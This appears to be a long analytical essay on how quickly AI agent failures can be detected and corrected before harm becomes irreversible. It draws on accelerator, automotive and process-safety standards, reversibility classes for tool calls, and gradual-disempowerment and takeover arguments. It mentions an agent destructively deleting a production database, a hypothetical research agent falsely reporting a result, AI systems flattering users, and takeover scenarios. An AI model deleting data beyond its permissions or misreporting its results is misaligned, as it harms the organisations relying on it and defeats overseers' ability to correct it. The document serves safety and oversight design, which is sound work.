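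Some physical systems have several thresholds between no harm and total loss. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) lists them for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. When a proton beam about a millimetre wide strikes a superconducting magnet, 10 to 100 joules can be enough to cause a quench, in which part of the magnet loses its superconductivity and heats up. Operators can normally recover from a quench by cooling the magnet. Lasting damage to the magnet becomes likely at 100,000 joules or more, at least a thousand times the energy that can cause a quench. Above 10 million joules, the paper lists massive damage for every kind of component it covers. The superconducting cavities that accelerate the beam are more easily damaged than the magnets, starting at 1,000 joules, which would only quench a magnet.

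These figures measure energy rather than time, and they apply to sudden impacts. But they show why assuming a single point of no return may be too simple, since the same beam loss can be a temporary problem for one component and a permanent one for another.

### How engineers compare the two times

Engineers who protect dangerous machinery already know this timing ratio. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, defines almost the same quantity for the LHC. The available time runs from the start of a failure until a given safeguard can no longer prevent a given consequence. The response time divided by the available time must be below 1. Sakharov warns against operating close to 1, because the response may take longer than expected if equipment has deteriorated, and the failure may develop faster than modelled.

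He divides the response time into five parts. The table shows the equivalent parts for an AI agent with access to a company's servers, using invented times.

| Part of the response | At the LHC | For an AI agent | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An instrument registers the problem | A monitor flags a suspicious command | 2 minutes |
| Logic | The protection system evaluates the reading | An engineer decides that the warning is genuine | 10 minutes |
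| Communication | A signal reaches the equipment | The engineer contacts someone who may act | 5 minutes |
| Action | The equipment starts to extract the beam | An administrator revokes the agent's access | 3 minutes |
| Physical response | The beam leaves the machine | Tasks already running come to an end | 10 minutes |

If the harm becomes irreversible after an hour, the ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. A perfect monitor would lower it only to 28/60, or 0.47. Letting the monitor revoke access automatically would save at least the 15 minutes taken by the human decision and the message, lowering the ratio to 0.25 or less. Sakharov similarly distinguishes an alarm, which informs people, from an interlock, which directly restricts what the machine can do next. With an interlock, false alarms interrupt useful work, and Sakharov adds that frequent unnecessary interventions can obscure real faults.

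In his definition, the point of no return depends on the safeguard as well as on the hazard. This applies to AI failures too. Grigorev could not have restored his database on his own, but Amazon's support staff could. The time to irreversibility therefore depends on who responds and with what tools, as well as on the harm, so a developer can lengthen it by arranging access to better tools in advance.

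Carmakers make a similar comparison using the "fault tolerant time interval" from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines this interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than the interval. For example, if a steering fault could become dangerous after 200 milliseconds and the car takes 80 milliseconds to detect it, the car must reach a safe state in less than 120 milliseconds.

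Detection and correction must both finish before the harm becomes irreversible. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a self-driving system in which a fault in the main channel triggers a switch to a fall-back channel, and every step of the switch uses some of the available time. Spreading a function over many components in the car adds delays, while a central computer removes some of them but creates a single point of failure. A company that routes every warning about its AI agents through one central team faces a similar trade-off.

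According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the fault tolerant time interval and divide it up but gives very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues say that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers introduce a fault in a test or simulation and measure how long the score takes to pass a chosen threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its interval. Engineers still have to use judgement to set the threshold, but they no longer judge each event separately, which makes the results comparable.

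Chemical plants and refineries use a measure called "process safety time". *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, measures it from a failure to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. The standard IEC 61508-4, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, instead measures from the failure to the moment by which the protective action must be complete. Suppose a vessel would burst 60 seconds after a fault, and its pressure keeps rising for 15 seconds after a valve cuts off the supply. The process safety time is 60 seconds by EEMUA's definition, but the valve has to close within 45 seconds to prevent the burst. An engineer who checked only that the valve closed within 60 seconds could wrongly accept one that took 50. A developer could make the same mistake with an AI agent by counting only the time until someone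 revokes its access and ignoring the tasks that are still running.

In a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis (2025), a member of the committee for IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, said that the term is confusing and that people often use it wrongly. The committee was then revising the standard and discussing the term's definition.

Part of the available time passes before anyone can detect a problem. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a trade magazine for refineries, therefore divides process safety time into the time until a measurement reaches the safety system's trigger level and the time left for the system to act. In one of its examples, the cooling water fails and the temperature quickly rises past a proposed trigger level of 400°C. The safety system must act before a pipe wall reaches 280°C, and the engineers estimate that it needs 15 to 60 seconds. A higher trigger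 level leaves less time to act, but a lower one makes an unnecessary shutdown more likely. A developer faces the same trade-off when setting the level of suspicion at which a monitor stops an AI agent.

A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half of the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, considers this a judgement about how cautious to be, not a calculated result. In the race model, a response that takes half the mean time to impact would prevent only 61% of harms. Engineers instead halve the shortest time in which the harm could occur, or the time under the worst operating conditions. A harm that arrives at a constant rate could occur arbitrarily soon, so no response would be fast enough to meet the rule.

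An AI developer who wants to use this kind of argument therefore needs a minimum time to irreversibility, not an average from past incidents. For some harms, a minimum can be built into the system, as with Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions, provided that the agent cannot shorten or bypass it. A leaked document has no such minimum, because a stranger might copy it within a second.

Process engineers also distinguish between a hazardous event and a harmful one. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* reports that, under that edition, whether a hazardous event causes harm depends on whether anyone or anything is exposed and, where people are in danger, whether they can escape. For example, a toxic leak in an empty building is a hazardous event but might not injure anyone. Reducing exposure can therefore prevent harm even when the response to the leak comes too late.

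### Failures too fast for any response

Some failures leave no time for detection and correction. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that an automated stock trading system can go from apparent normality to catastrophe before operators realise anything is wrong. A few of the LHC's beam failures become unacceptable within one or a few turns. A proton circles the 26.7-kilometre ring in about 89 microseconds, so software is generally too slow and dedicated hardware has to extract the beam. Even that hardware can't respond in time to the fastest failures, which occur while a beam is entering or leaving the ring, so absorbers and collimators, blocks of material placed in advance to intercept stray protons, have to protect the equipment.

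Sakharov calls this passive protection. An absorber has no detection latency because it doesn't detect anything, and it works if it is in the right place and can take the energy. The closest equivalents for an AI agent are limits that apply to every action without anyone having to recognise a failure, such as an account with little money in it or a password that lacks permission to delete backups. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for an on-call engineer to intervene, but a permission limit would have worked immediately.

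Passive protection can fail if its designers underestimate what it has to withstand. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the LHC caused extensive damage and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium flow was far greater than in the worst accident that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible, and the accident led to a new assessment and changes to the protection. A spending limit for an AI agent could fail in a similar way if its developers planned for only one agent but a thousand copies each spent up to the limit.

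When a fault leaves no time for correction, a safeguard has to be working before the fault occurs. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation* (2015) analyses an electronic system in which even a very brief mistaken current to an actuator counts as dangerous. A watchdog, a component that monitors the main controller, can disable the system. If the controller fails while the watchdog and its switch work, the paper assumes that the system shuts down safely. If the watchdog has already failed unnoticed, the controller's failure is dangerous. The order of the failures therefore matters, and the time available to find a broken safeguard is the time until the next fault.

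Detection can help even with failures that are too fast to correct, because developers may notice a broken safeguard before it is needed. If a permission check on an AI agent stops working, the developers may have weeks or only minutes to notice before the agent tries something the check should have blocked. Testing can shorten the time a broken safeguard goes unnoticed, but Sakharov warns that a successful test of one part doesn't show that the complete protection will work. For an AI agent, a complete test would include attempting a forbidden deletion on a copy of the system and confirming that the data are still there.

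## Which failures are neither clearly low-stakes nor clearly high-stakes?

The models so far describe how a harm develops over time, but the distinction between low and high stakes also depends on how many acts the harm takes. Harms that take few acts often happen quickly, as when PocketOS lost its database. But a single act may do no damage for months, and thousands of small acts may do a great deal of damage within an hour.

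In a comment on a Redwood Research blog post, a reader disputed the claim that, where a few actions can do serious harm, it is important to sometimes block suspicious ones until someone has reviewed them. The reader argued that an action that is catastrophic on its own does not always have to be blocked on the spot, and gave two examples. An AI system might produce a batch of data that would make the next generation of models misaligned, but its developers would have plenty of time to catch the problem before training on the data. Or it might write code that is catastrophically insecure but rarely runs.

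### One harmful act and a long wait

Suppose the developers in the first example plan to start training in 30 days. A check finds the bad data after 10 days, and removing it takes one more day. The timing ratio is 11/30, or about 0.37. The setting is high-stakes by definition because one act was enough to cause the harm, but the developers had 30 days to find and remove the data.

The deadline for finding the bad data could also be set later than the start of training. Developers who find it a week into training can still throw the new model away and lose a week of computing. Once that model is in use, or has helped produce data for its own successor, there is much more to trace and undo. But the wait before training is useful only if someone checks the data during it. If none of the developers' checks can detect the flaw, they will learn of it only when the new model misbehaves, whether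 they waited 30 days or 60.

The wait before insecure code does harm is uncertain. Suppose an agent writes the routine that restarts a company's systems after a power failure, and leaves a flaw that lets intruders in whenever the routine runs. Power failures come at random, about once every 300 days. Reviewers need 20 days on average to find the flaw and two days to fix it. The ratio of the average repair time to the average wait is only 22/300, or 0.07, and by the race formula from the previous section, the fix comes first 93% of the time. A company with ten such flaws in unrelated routines would still have about an even chance that at least one did harm before it was fixed.

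The code has a lower ratio than the training data but is harder to defend in a safety argument, because the training date guarantees at least 30 days, whereas a power failure could happen tomorrow. The wait is also long only if nobody can choose when the code runs. An attacker who could trigger a restart would shorten it from months to however long it took to find the flaw.

In both examples, developers can guarantee a minimum by requiring a review before first use. The agent can keep working in the meantime, so this disrupts the work less than stopping the agent at each suspicious step.

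### One false result and a large decision

An agent's mistake can also cause harm through a decision people make. Suppose an AI research agent falsely reports that a new training method permanently removes a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons. In 60 days, the company will rely on this result to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody can take them back after that.

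Meanwhile, other researchers and AI systems build on the result. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes such error cascades, in which errors in one system's output grow as other systems rely on it. Correction then takes longer the later the error is found, because the company must also check the later work before it knows which of its reasons for publishing still hold. Suppose correction takes five days, plus half a day for every day the error went unnoticed. If someone finds the error after 30 days, correction takes 20 days and the ratio is 50/60, or 0.83. If someone finds it after 40 days, correction takes 25 days and the ratio is 65/60, or 1.08. The ten-day delay in detection adds fifteen days to the total, and day 36 is the last day on which detection would be early enough.

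These figures apply only if the company cannot postpone the decision. If it can do so as soon as anyone doubts the result, the ratio includes only the 30 days until detection and falls to 0.5. A company that relies on AI research can therefore lower its risk by keeping its largest decisions easy to postpone, even if it cannot check the research any faster.

### A small harm that nobody can undo

Some harms are irreversible from the start but limited in size. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails might send one customer's home address to another. Once the recipient has read it, nobody can undo the disclosure, so the time to irreversibility is practically zero and the ratio has no upper limit. Yet a company may reasonably accept occasional leaks like this and regard the setting as low-stakes, or in Christiano's terms, as one where ρ is small.

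The timing ratio doesn't measure the size of a harm, so on that ratio alone the lost address could score the same as a stolen customer database. The thesis therefore has to be restricted to harms that matter. For the company, the harm that matters is probably the total number of disclosures. If the agent answers 10,000 emails a day and wrongly discloses an address in one of every 100,000, that is one disclosure every ten days. Suppose the company considers 100 disclosures unacceptable. The agent would take 1,000 days to reach that number. If the company needs 30 days to notice the pattern and retrain the agent, the ratio for the total is 30/1,000, or 0.03.

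That calculation holds only if each email discloses a single address. If one email could contain the whole customer database, the first mistake might exceed the limit. In that case, capping how many records the agent can read at once would help, but faster detection would not.

### Many copies failing in the same hour

Suppose 5,000 small shops use copies of one AI agent to order stock. After an update, every copy misreads the pack size and orders a hundred times too much, all within the same hour. Any small group of these orders matters little except to the shops involved, so the setting is low-stakes if judged by the number of acts it takes to cause serious harm, but high-stakes if judged by how quickly the failures happen.

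The suppliers ship after eight hours and accept no returns. The agent's developer notices the problem after one hour, and its staff need another ten hours to cancel all 5,000 orders at 500 an hour. The ratio of time needed to time available is 11/8, or about 1.4. By the deadline, the staff have cancelled 3,500 orders, and the 1,500 shops whose orders remain have to pay.

If the same 5,000 mistakes had occurred over 50 days, at 100 a day, the staff would have needed only 12 minutes to cancel each day's orders. With an hour to notice the mistakes, the ratio would have been 0.15. Both versions have the same number of mistakes and the same average error rate over the 50 days, but when the mistakes are simultaneous, the same people have to correct them all at once. A command that cancelled every order together would bring the ratio close to 1/8, even if all 5,000 mistakes happened at once.

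### Small changes over many years

Harm can also come from small changes that nobody understands, as in Christiano's world of safeguards, where every decision is low-stakes.

Suppose a tax authority gives more of its work to AI agents each year and doesn't replace the officials who leave, so it loses 10% of its remaining experienced staff each year. It needs at least half the original number to do the work without the agents and train successors. It will drop below half after about 6.6 years, since 0.9^6.6 is about 0.5. After five years, an inquiry finds that the agents' decisions have drifted away from the law. New budgets and contracts take another two years to stop the loss of staff. The ratio is then 7/6.6, or about 1.1, and the authority can no longer manage without the agents. If the inquiry had reported after three years, the loss would have stopped after five, with a ratio of 0.76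 and 59% of the staff left.

The following table compares the six cases. A dagger (†) marks figures invented for illustration. The others follow from the description of the case.

| Case | Harmful acts | Time to irreversibility | Detection latency | Correction time | Timing ratio | Stakes by definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad training data | 1 | 30 days† | 10 days† | 1 day† | 0.37 | High |
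| Insecure code that rarely runs | 1 | 300 days on average† | 20 days on average† | 2 days† | 0.07 | High |
| False research result | 1 | 60 days† | 30 days† | 20 days† | 0.83 | High |
| Disclosure of one address | 1 | Practically zero | 1 day† | Nobody can undo it | No upper limit | Low |
| Many copies in one hour | 5,000† | 8 hours† | 1 hour† | 10 hours† | 1.4 | Low by number of acts, high by time |
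| Slow deterioration | Thousands | 6.6 years† | 5 years† | 2 years† | 1.1 | Low |

By definition, the first three cases are high-stakes even though the correction comes in time, and the disclosure and the slow deterioration are low-stakes even though the correction comes too late. Other estimates would change some of the ratios. If training started after a week, the first ratio would be 11/7, or about 1.6. The table shows that such combinations are possible, but not how common they are.

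### Gradual disempowerment

The tax authority is a small example of what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through steady improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. All three have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. As AI takes over this work, the incentive to look after people weakens. Anyone who refuses to hand work over to AI risks losing out to competitors who agree to it.

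The changes also reinforce one another. People who lose their wages have less political influence, and a government that depends less on them has less reason to restore that influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect the outcome to be permanent, even if no AI system seeks power.

It is hard to say when such a harm begins. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. The ratio needs a starting point, but the choice doesn't affect whether the correction comes in time. An earlier start adds the same number of years to the time until the correction and the time until the harm is irreversible, so the ratio moves closer to 1 but never crosses it. If we start the tax authority's clock 20 years earlier, when it bought its first automated system,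 the ratio changes from 7/6.6 to 27/26.6, or from about 1.1 to about 1.02.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for its goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse.

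Her example is set in 2040. For years, AI systems have spread false information, made household devices easier to attack, extended surveillance and put people out of work. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People no longer trust what they read, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

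An accumulative catastrophe in this sense is only partly a diffuse failure, because its last stage could take days. The slow stage matters because it leaves less time to respond to the fast one. Suppose a city can restore its power two days after an attack, while its hospitals and water pumps can run for five days without it. The ratio of repair time to reserve time is 0.4. Now suppose staff losses and distrust lengthen the repair by 20% a year, and the reserves shrink by 10% a year. The ratio then grows by a third each year, to 0.53, 0.71, 0.95 and finally 1.26. In the fourth year, repair takes longer than the reserves last, so the city could no longer survive the blackout, even if nothing happened that year to draw attention to the change.

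Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing the spread of Covid-19. Interconnection makes a global crisis more plausible but doesn't show that nobody could recover from it. She also considers the objection that nobody can track so many interacting changes, and replies that the complexity is a reason to monitor them, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. She thinks decisive risks require central control of advanced AI development and a rapid emergency response, while accumulative risks require many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find.

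### Why a slow harm can be corrected too late

A slow harm leaves more time to respond, but the response may also be slow. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says people might fail to notice because AI systems will be numerous, think quickly and have seen far more data about their field than any person. People who deploy an AI system now often have to understand it quite well. He expects that deployment could also be automated, which would leave fewer people able to recognise that something had gone wrong.

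The harm may also become irreversible long before it is visible. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which could be years before usual milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AI. In the tax authority example, taxpayers might notice nothing until the tenth year, when the agents make an error that no remaining official can correct. Someone who counted the available time up to that error would get a ratio of 7/10 and conclude that there had been time to spare. People can also lose influence gradually, in which case a single date is only an approximation.

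Even early detection may not help. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Their detection latency was short, but they had no correction available, so the ratio was above 1 however early they noticed.

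The same example raises the question of whether such a change is harmful. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett points out that people don't generally regard the decline of the aristocracy as bad, and he has argued that gradual, peaceful disempowerment of humans could be good from an impartial point of view. The timing ratio cannot settle this, because people have to decide separately whether they would want to reverse the change.

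### Would people notice and respond?

The most direct objection to worrying about slow harms now is that there will be time to address them later. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, argues that an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup may become apparent only when it is too late to respond, while gradual disempowerment would happen in the open. The notes suggest leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until it begins, when people would understand it better and could use powerful AI to deal with it.

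This argument that the ratio will be well below 1 depends on people recognising the problem early and correcting it quickly, as well as on a distant deadline. The notes go on to describe how people might fail to do either. Companies might sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down long-term risks, because customers prefer them. Several hundred officials and executives would have to agree on a response, and many might believe, for ideological reasons, that nothing of value was being lost. Rival countries might be unable to verify each other's AI systems without exposing their own secrets. The author found this story more convincing than expected but still thinks changes on that scale are unlikely.

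A second objection is that power is more likely to become concentrated. Even if AI systems do all the work, people will own the companies and receive the income. The notes put the chance that everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment, though this is only a guess. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win votes by opposing a policy that left people starving. The critic asks for one simple story in which every step is plausible. One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment seemed possible even if the conditions the critic relies on did not fully break down.

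This dispute is mostly about whether the harm will happen. The two sides are closer on reversibility, since the critic accepts that the conditions protecting people today would be difficult to restore once lost. With power concentration, one change can also have different ratios for different people. A few owners and officials might be able to reverse it for decades after everyone else no longer could, though they may not want to.

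Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both leave out social resistance. They describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, as if society would look on passively. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. People who lose their jobs today are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Such resistance would shorten detection time, because workers feel the effects of a change long before an inquiry reports on it. But Jedlička concedes that early machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and he offers his historical cases as aids to thought rather than as predictions.

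His paper also describes the opposite process, technological lock-in, in which a choice becomes hard to reverse because others have invested in it and built their routines around it. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, and the outcome of the Civil War helped make one of them the standard. A country's choice of AI systems for its courts or schools could become just as hard to reverse, for reasons that have little to do with AI, while the trend still looked harmless. However, Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so later adopters could learn from others' mistakes while they still have a choice.

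Nobody has yet measured how quickly this is happening. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* presents a mathematical model of the race between AI and its overseers, but only as a proof of concept for one part of an early-warning system. An organisation could start more simply by measuring its own correction time. The tax authority could run one office without its AI agents for a week each year and record what share of the work got done. A fall from 90% to 70% in two years would be a warning, even if nobody had found a wrong decision.

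## How far can the actions of AI agents be undone?

An organisation that measures its correction time also needs to know which of its agents' actions it can correct at all. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts single tool calls into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). A tool call is a request an AI agent makes to another program, such as a file editor or a payment service. The rating assumes that the call does exactly what the agent asked, so it covers mistaken requests but not broken tools.

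| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent has changed | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then report |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
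| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act alone |

R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The actor must already have permission to write it back without help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might meet only the first condition. Grigorev's deleted course platform would count as R3, because a snapshot existed but only Amazon's staff could restore it.

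R2 covers compensation, which makes up for a change without fully reversing it. Suppose an AI agent cancels 40 hotel rooms by mistake, the hotel resells them within two hours, and the travel agency notices after five hours. The agency cannot get the rooms back, and the timing ratio for restoration is at least 5/2, or 2.5. But the guests arrive in ten days, and booking similar rooms elsewhere takes another 19 hours, so the ratio for compensation is 24/240, or 0.1. Which ratio matters depends on whether similar rooms are acceptable. Waghmare and Sufi leave that judgement to the actor whose authority they are assessing, which here would be the agency, although the guests are the ones who would stay in the rooms.

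The same tool can fall into different classes. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. A developer can lower a file edit to R1 by saving the file first, provided the system confirms the copy before the edit, but a saved copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

### How many actions are irreversible?

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other programs. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0 (changes nothing) and 21.5% in R4 (irreversible), which leaves about 16% for the three classes in between. Of the 203 tools that can change something, 57% are R4. Part of this pattern comes from the method. They classed each tool by the broadest effect it can have, which pushes tools with many uses towards R4, so the figures are weaker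 evidence for a sharp line between harmless and irreversible actions than they first appear.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where agents make many small edits. At that rate, ten agents that each make 1,000 calls a day would take about 80 irreversible actions a day, few enough for a person to approve each one in advance.

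The 0.8% is a rough estimate. Anthropic's model Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They looked at each call in isolation and couldn't always tell a real action from a test. This method would also miss any series of calls that are each reversible but together do something irreversible.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. Tools that use the protocol can carry hints from their makers, such as that a tool is read-only or may be destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their five classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own label for 118 of them (24.5%). Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the hints cannot express compensation, so all 13 comparable R2 tools got a different class. But the choice of label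 would often change what an agent may do. Under the hints, 20 tools could run without approval where Waghmare and Sufi's labels require it, and 41 tools would need approval where their labels don't require it. Ten tools rated R4 had hints that marked them as read-only.

Their own labels are drafts, which they wrote with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and gave a rating to 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six more lenient. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale:

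| Draft class | Tools rated in the review | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The review deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting the classes by their real frequency raises the match from 51% to about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the reviewer was a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. At least one AI suggestion was wrong, since it rated a browser search tool as harmless even though the tool can also write to a file.

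The near-total disagreement about R1 came partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on where and how a company uses a tool, so a label based on the tool alone can't account for them.

### When undoing a mistake erases someone's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works in practice. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases another person then edited it too. They tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways: restoring the whole file from a saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed it since, and a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the agent's changes from later ones. Each combination of edits and undo method gave the same result on all four versions of the file.

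| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work erased | No action, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | No action, later work kept | No action, later work kept |

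Restoring the whole file always brought back the original, so a test that only compared the result with the starting state would have counted every restore as a success. The same thing happened with SQLite, a widely used database program. After the agent's call had created a table and someone else had added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but destroyed the new row.

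Programmers use Git to keep successive versions of their code. Its standard undo command reversed an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes) by the agent. If a colleague had added a commit since then, however, the command removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. The command also failed when the agent's commit completed a merge of two versions. It restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress.

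Changes to existing database rows were harder to undo. SQLite made them permanent before the tool returned, so there was nothing left for a later rollback command to undo. The experimenters could restore the old values if they had saved them, but a safeguard blocked this if someone had changed the same row in the meantime.

A third set of tests closed browser tabs that contained unfinished text. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab recovered plain text that the page had never saved, but restarting the browser lost it. In the Safari set-up, even reopening the tab did not recover it. Text in a formatted editor disappeared in all three browsers, while a page that stored every keystroke locally lost nothing. Safari ran under different conditions from the other two, so the browser may not explain its different result.

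All of these experiments used invented files and drafts, and Waghmare and Sufi chose cases that seemed likely to reveal problems. They also made the edits one after another, so nobody was changing a file during recovery. The results show that an undo command can fail or do new damage, but they don't measure how often this happens in real deployments.

### How reversibility declines with time

In the file experiment, the outcome depended on whether someone else had edited the file before the recovery. The longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the more likely such an edit becomes. Suppose a file's other users edit it at random times, once every eight hours on average, and one edit in ten touches a line that the agent changed. The table compares this file with a deleted database that the provider keeps for 48 hours, and with a public post whose first reader arrives after ten minutes on average.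 It gives the chance that a complete recovery is still possible without erasing anyone's work.

| Time since the act | Deleted database | File, restored from a full copy | File, repaired by merging | Public post, removed before anyone reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 88% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 8 hours | 100% | 37% | 90% | Practically 0% |
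| 1 day | 100% | 5% | 74% | Practically 0% |
| 1 week | 0% | Practically 0% | 12% | Practically 0% |

If the company needs a day to notice a mistake, it can count on recovering the database, will probably be able to repair the file by merging, and has no realistic chance of undoing the post. The numbers are invented. Recovery becomes less likely over time for a different reason in each case: the database's undo period expires, later changes to the file pile up, and copies of the post spread. To slow the decline, a company can extend the undo period, lock the file until someone has checked the agent's edit, or delay publication.

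Companies' undo periods vary widely. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives users 48 hours to restore deleted storage. Replit (2025) keeps deleted databases for seven days, and Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* gives users 30 days to restore projects on its computer-vision platform. A deletion noticed after five days would be reversible at Replit and Roboflow but not at Railway. At Roboflow, however, anyone with permission to empty the trash can permanently delete its contents before the 30 days are up.

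A class that a developer assigns before an action therefore describes only how reversible the action is at first. An R1 edit can become R3 when a colleague has to sort out conflicting changes by hand, and R4 when the last saved copy expires. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calculates a "reversibility ratio" for a whole task before it begins, based on the tools it uses. The ratio can help to compare plans, but it cannot account for what other people later do to the same files. To compare an action with the company's detection latency, a developer needs to know how long its class will stay accurate.

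Even an action's starting class can be uncertain. Deleting PocketOS's data through Railway's website would have been R1. The command instead went through the programming interface, where Railway's documentation made it R4, but it turned out to be R3 because Railway's staff, and only they, could recover the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site even for customers who have not set up their own, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Recovering the data did not undo the disruption, which had by then lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

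### What snapshots and rollback can reach

An agent itself is easier to roll back than the changes it has made elsewhere. According to *Revisable by Design*, the developer can always cut the agent's context, the text it is working from, back to an earlier point.

Snapshots can reverse many changes inside the agent's own computing environment, but each method saves only part of it. *DeltaBox* (2026) compares the common methods. Copying files or taking a disk snapshot takes between 0.01 and 10 seconds and does not save running programs. A virtual machine snapshot made with Firecracker, a tool for running isolated systems, saves running programs but, in this comparison, not the files. Some widely used coding agents reset only the files, which loses, for example, the state of a debugging session. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, notes that after an agent has taken a few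 steps, the state to be restored extends beyond the database into the wider computing environment.

Newer systems save more at once. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its environment and keeps a record of the abandoned attempt, so the agent can try again without starting from nothing. Because restoration is fast, correction inside the environment may take only seconds, and the timing ratio then depends almost entirely on how long it takes to notice that something is wrong.

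Saved copies would help with few actions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents in simulated jobs such as banking, travel and customer service. The runs included 59 additions to files, but only 15 met the conditions for relying on a saved copy. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, saving copies would have reduced requests for human approval from 1,904 to 1,903. Most of the actions that needed approval affected something other than a private file.

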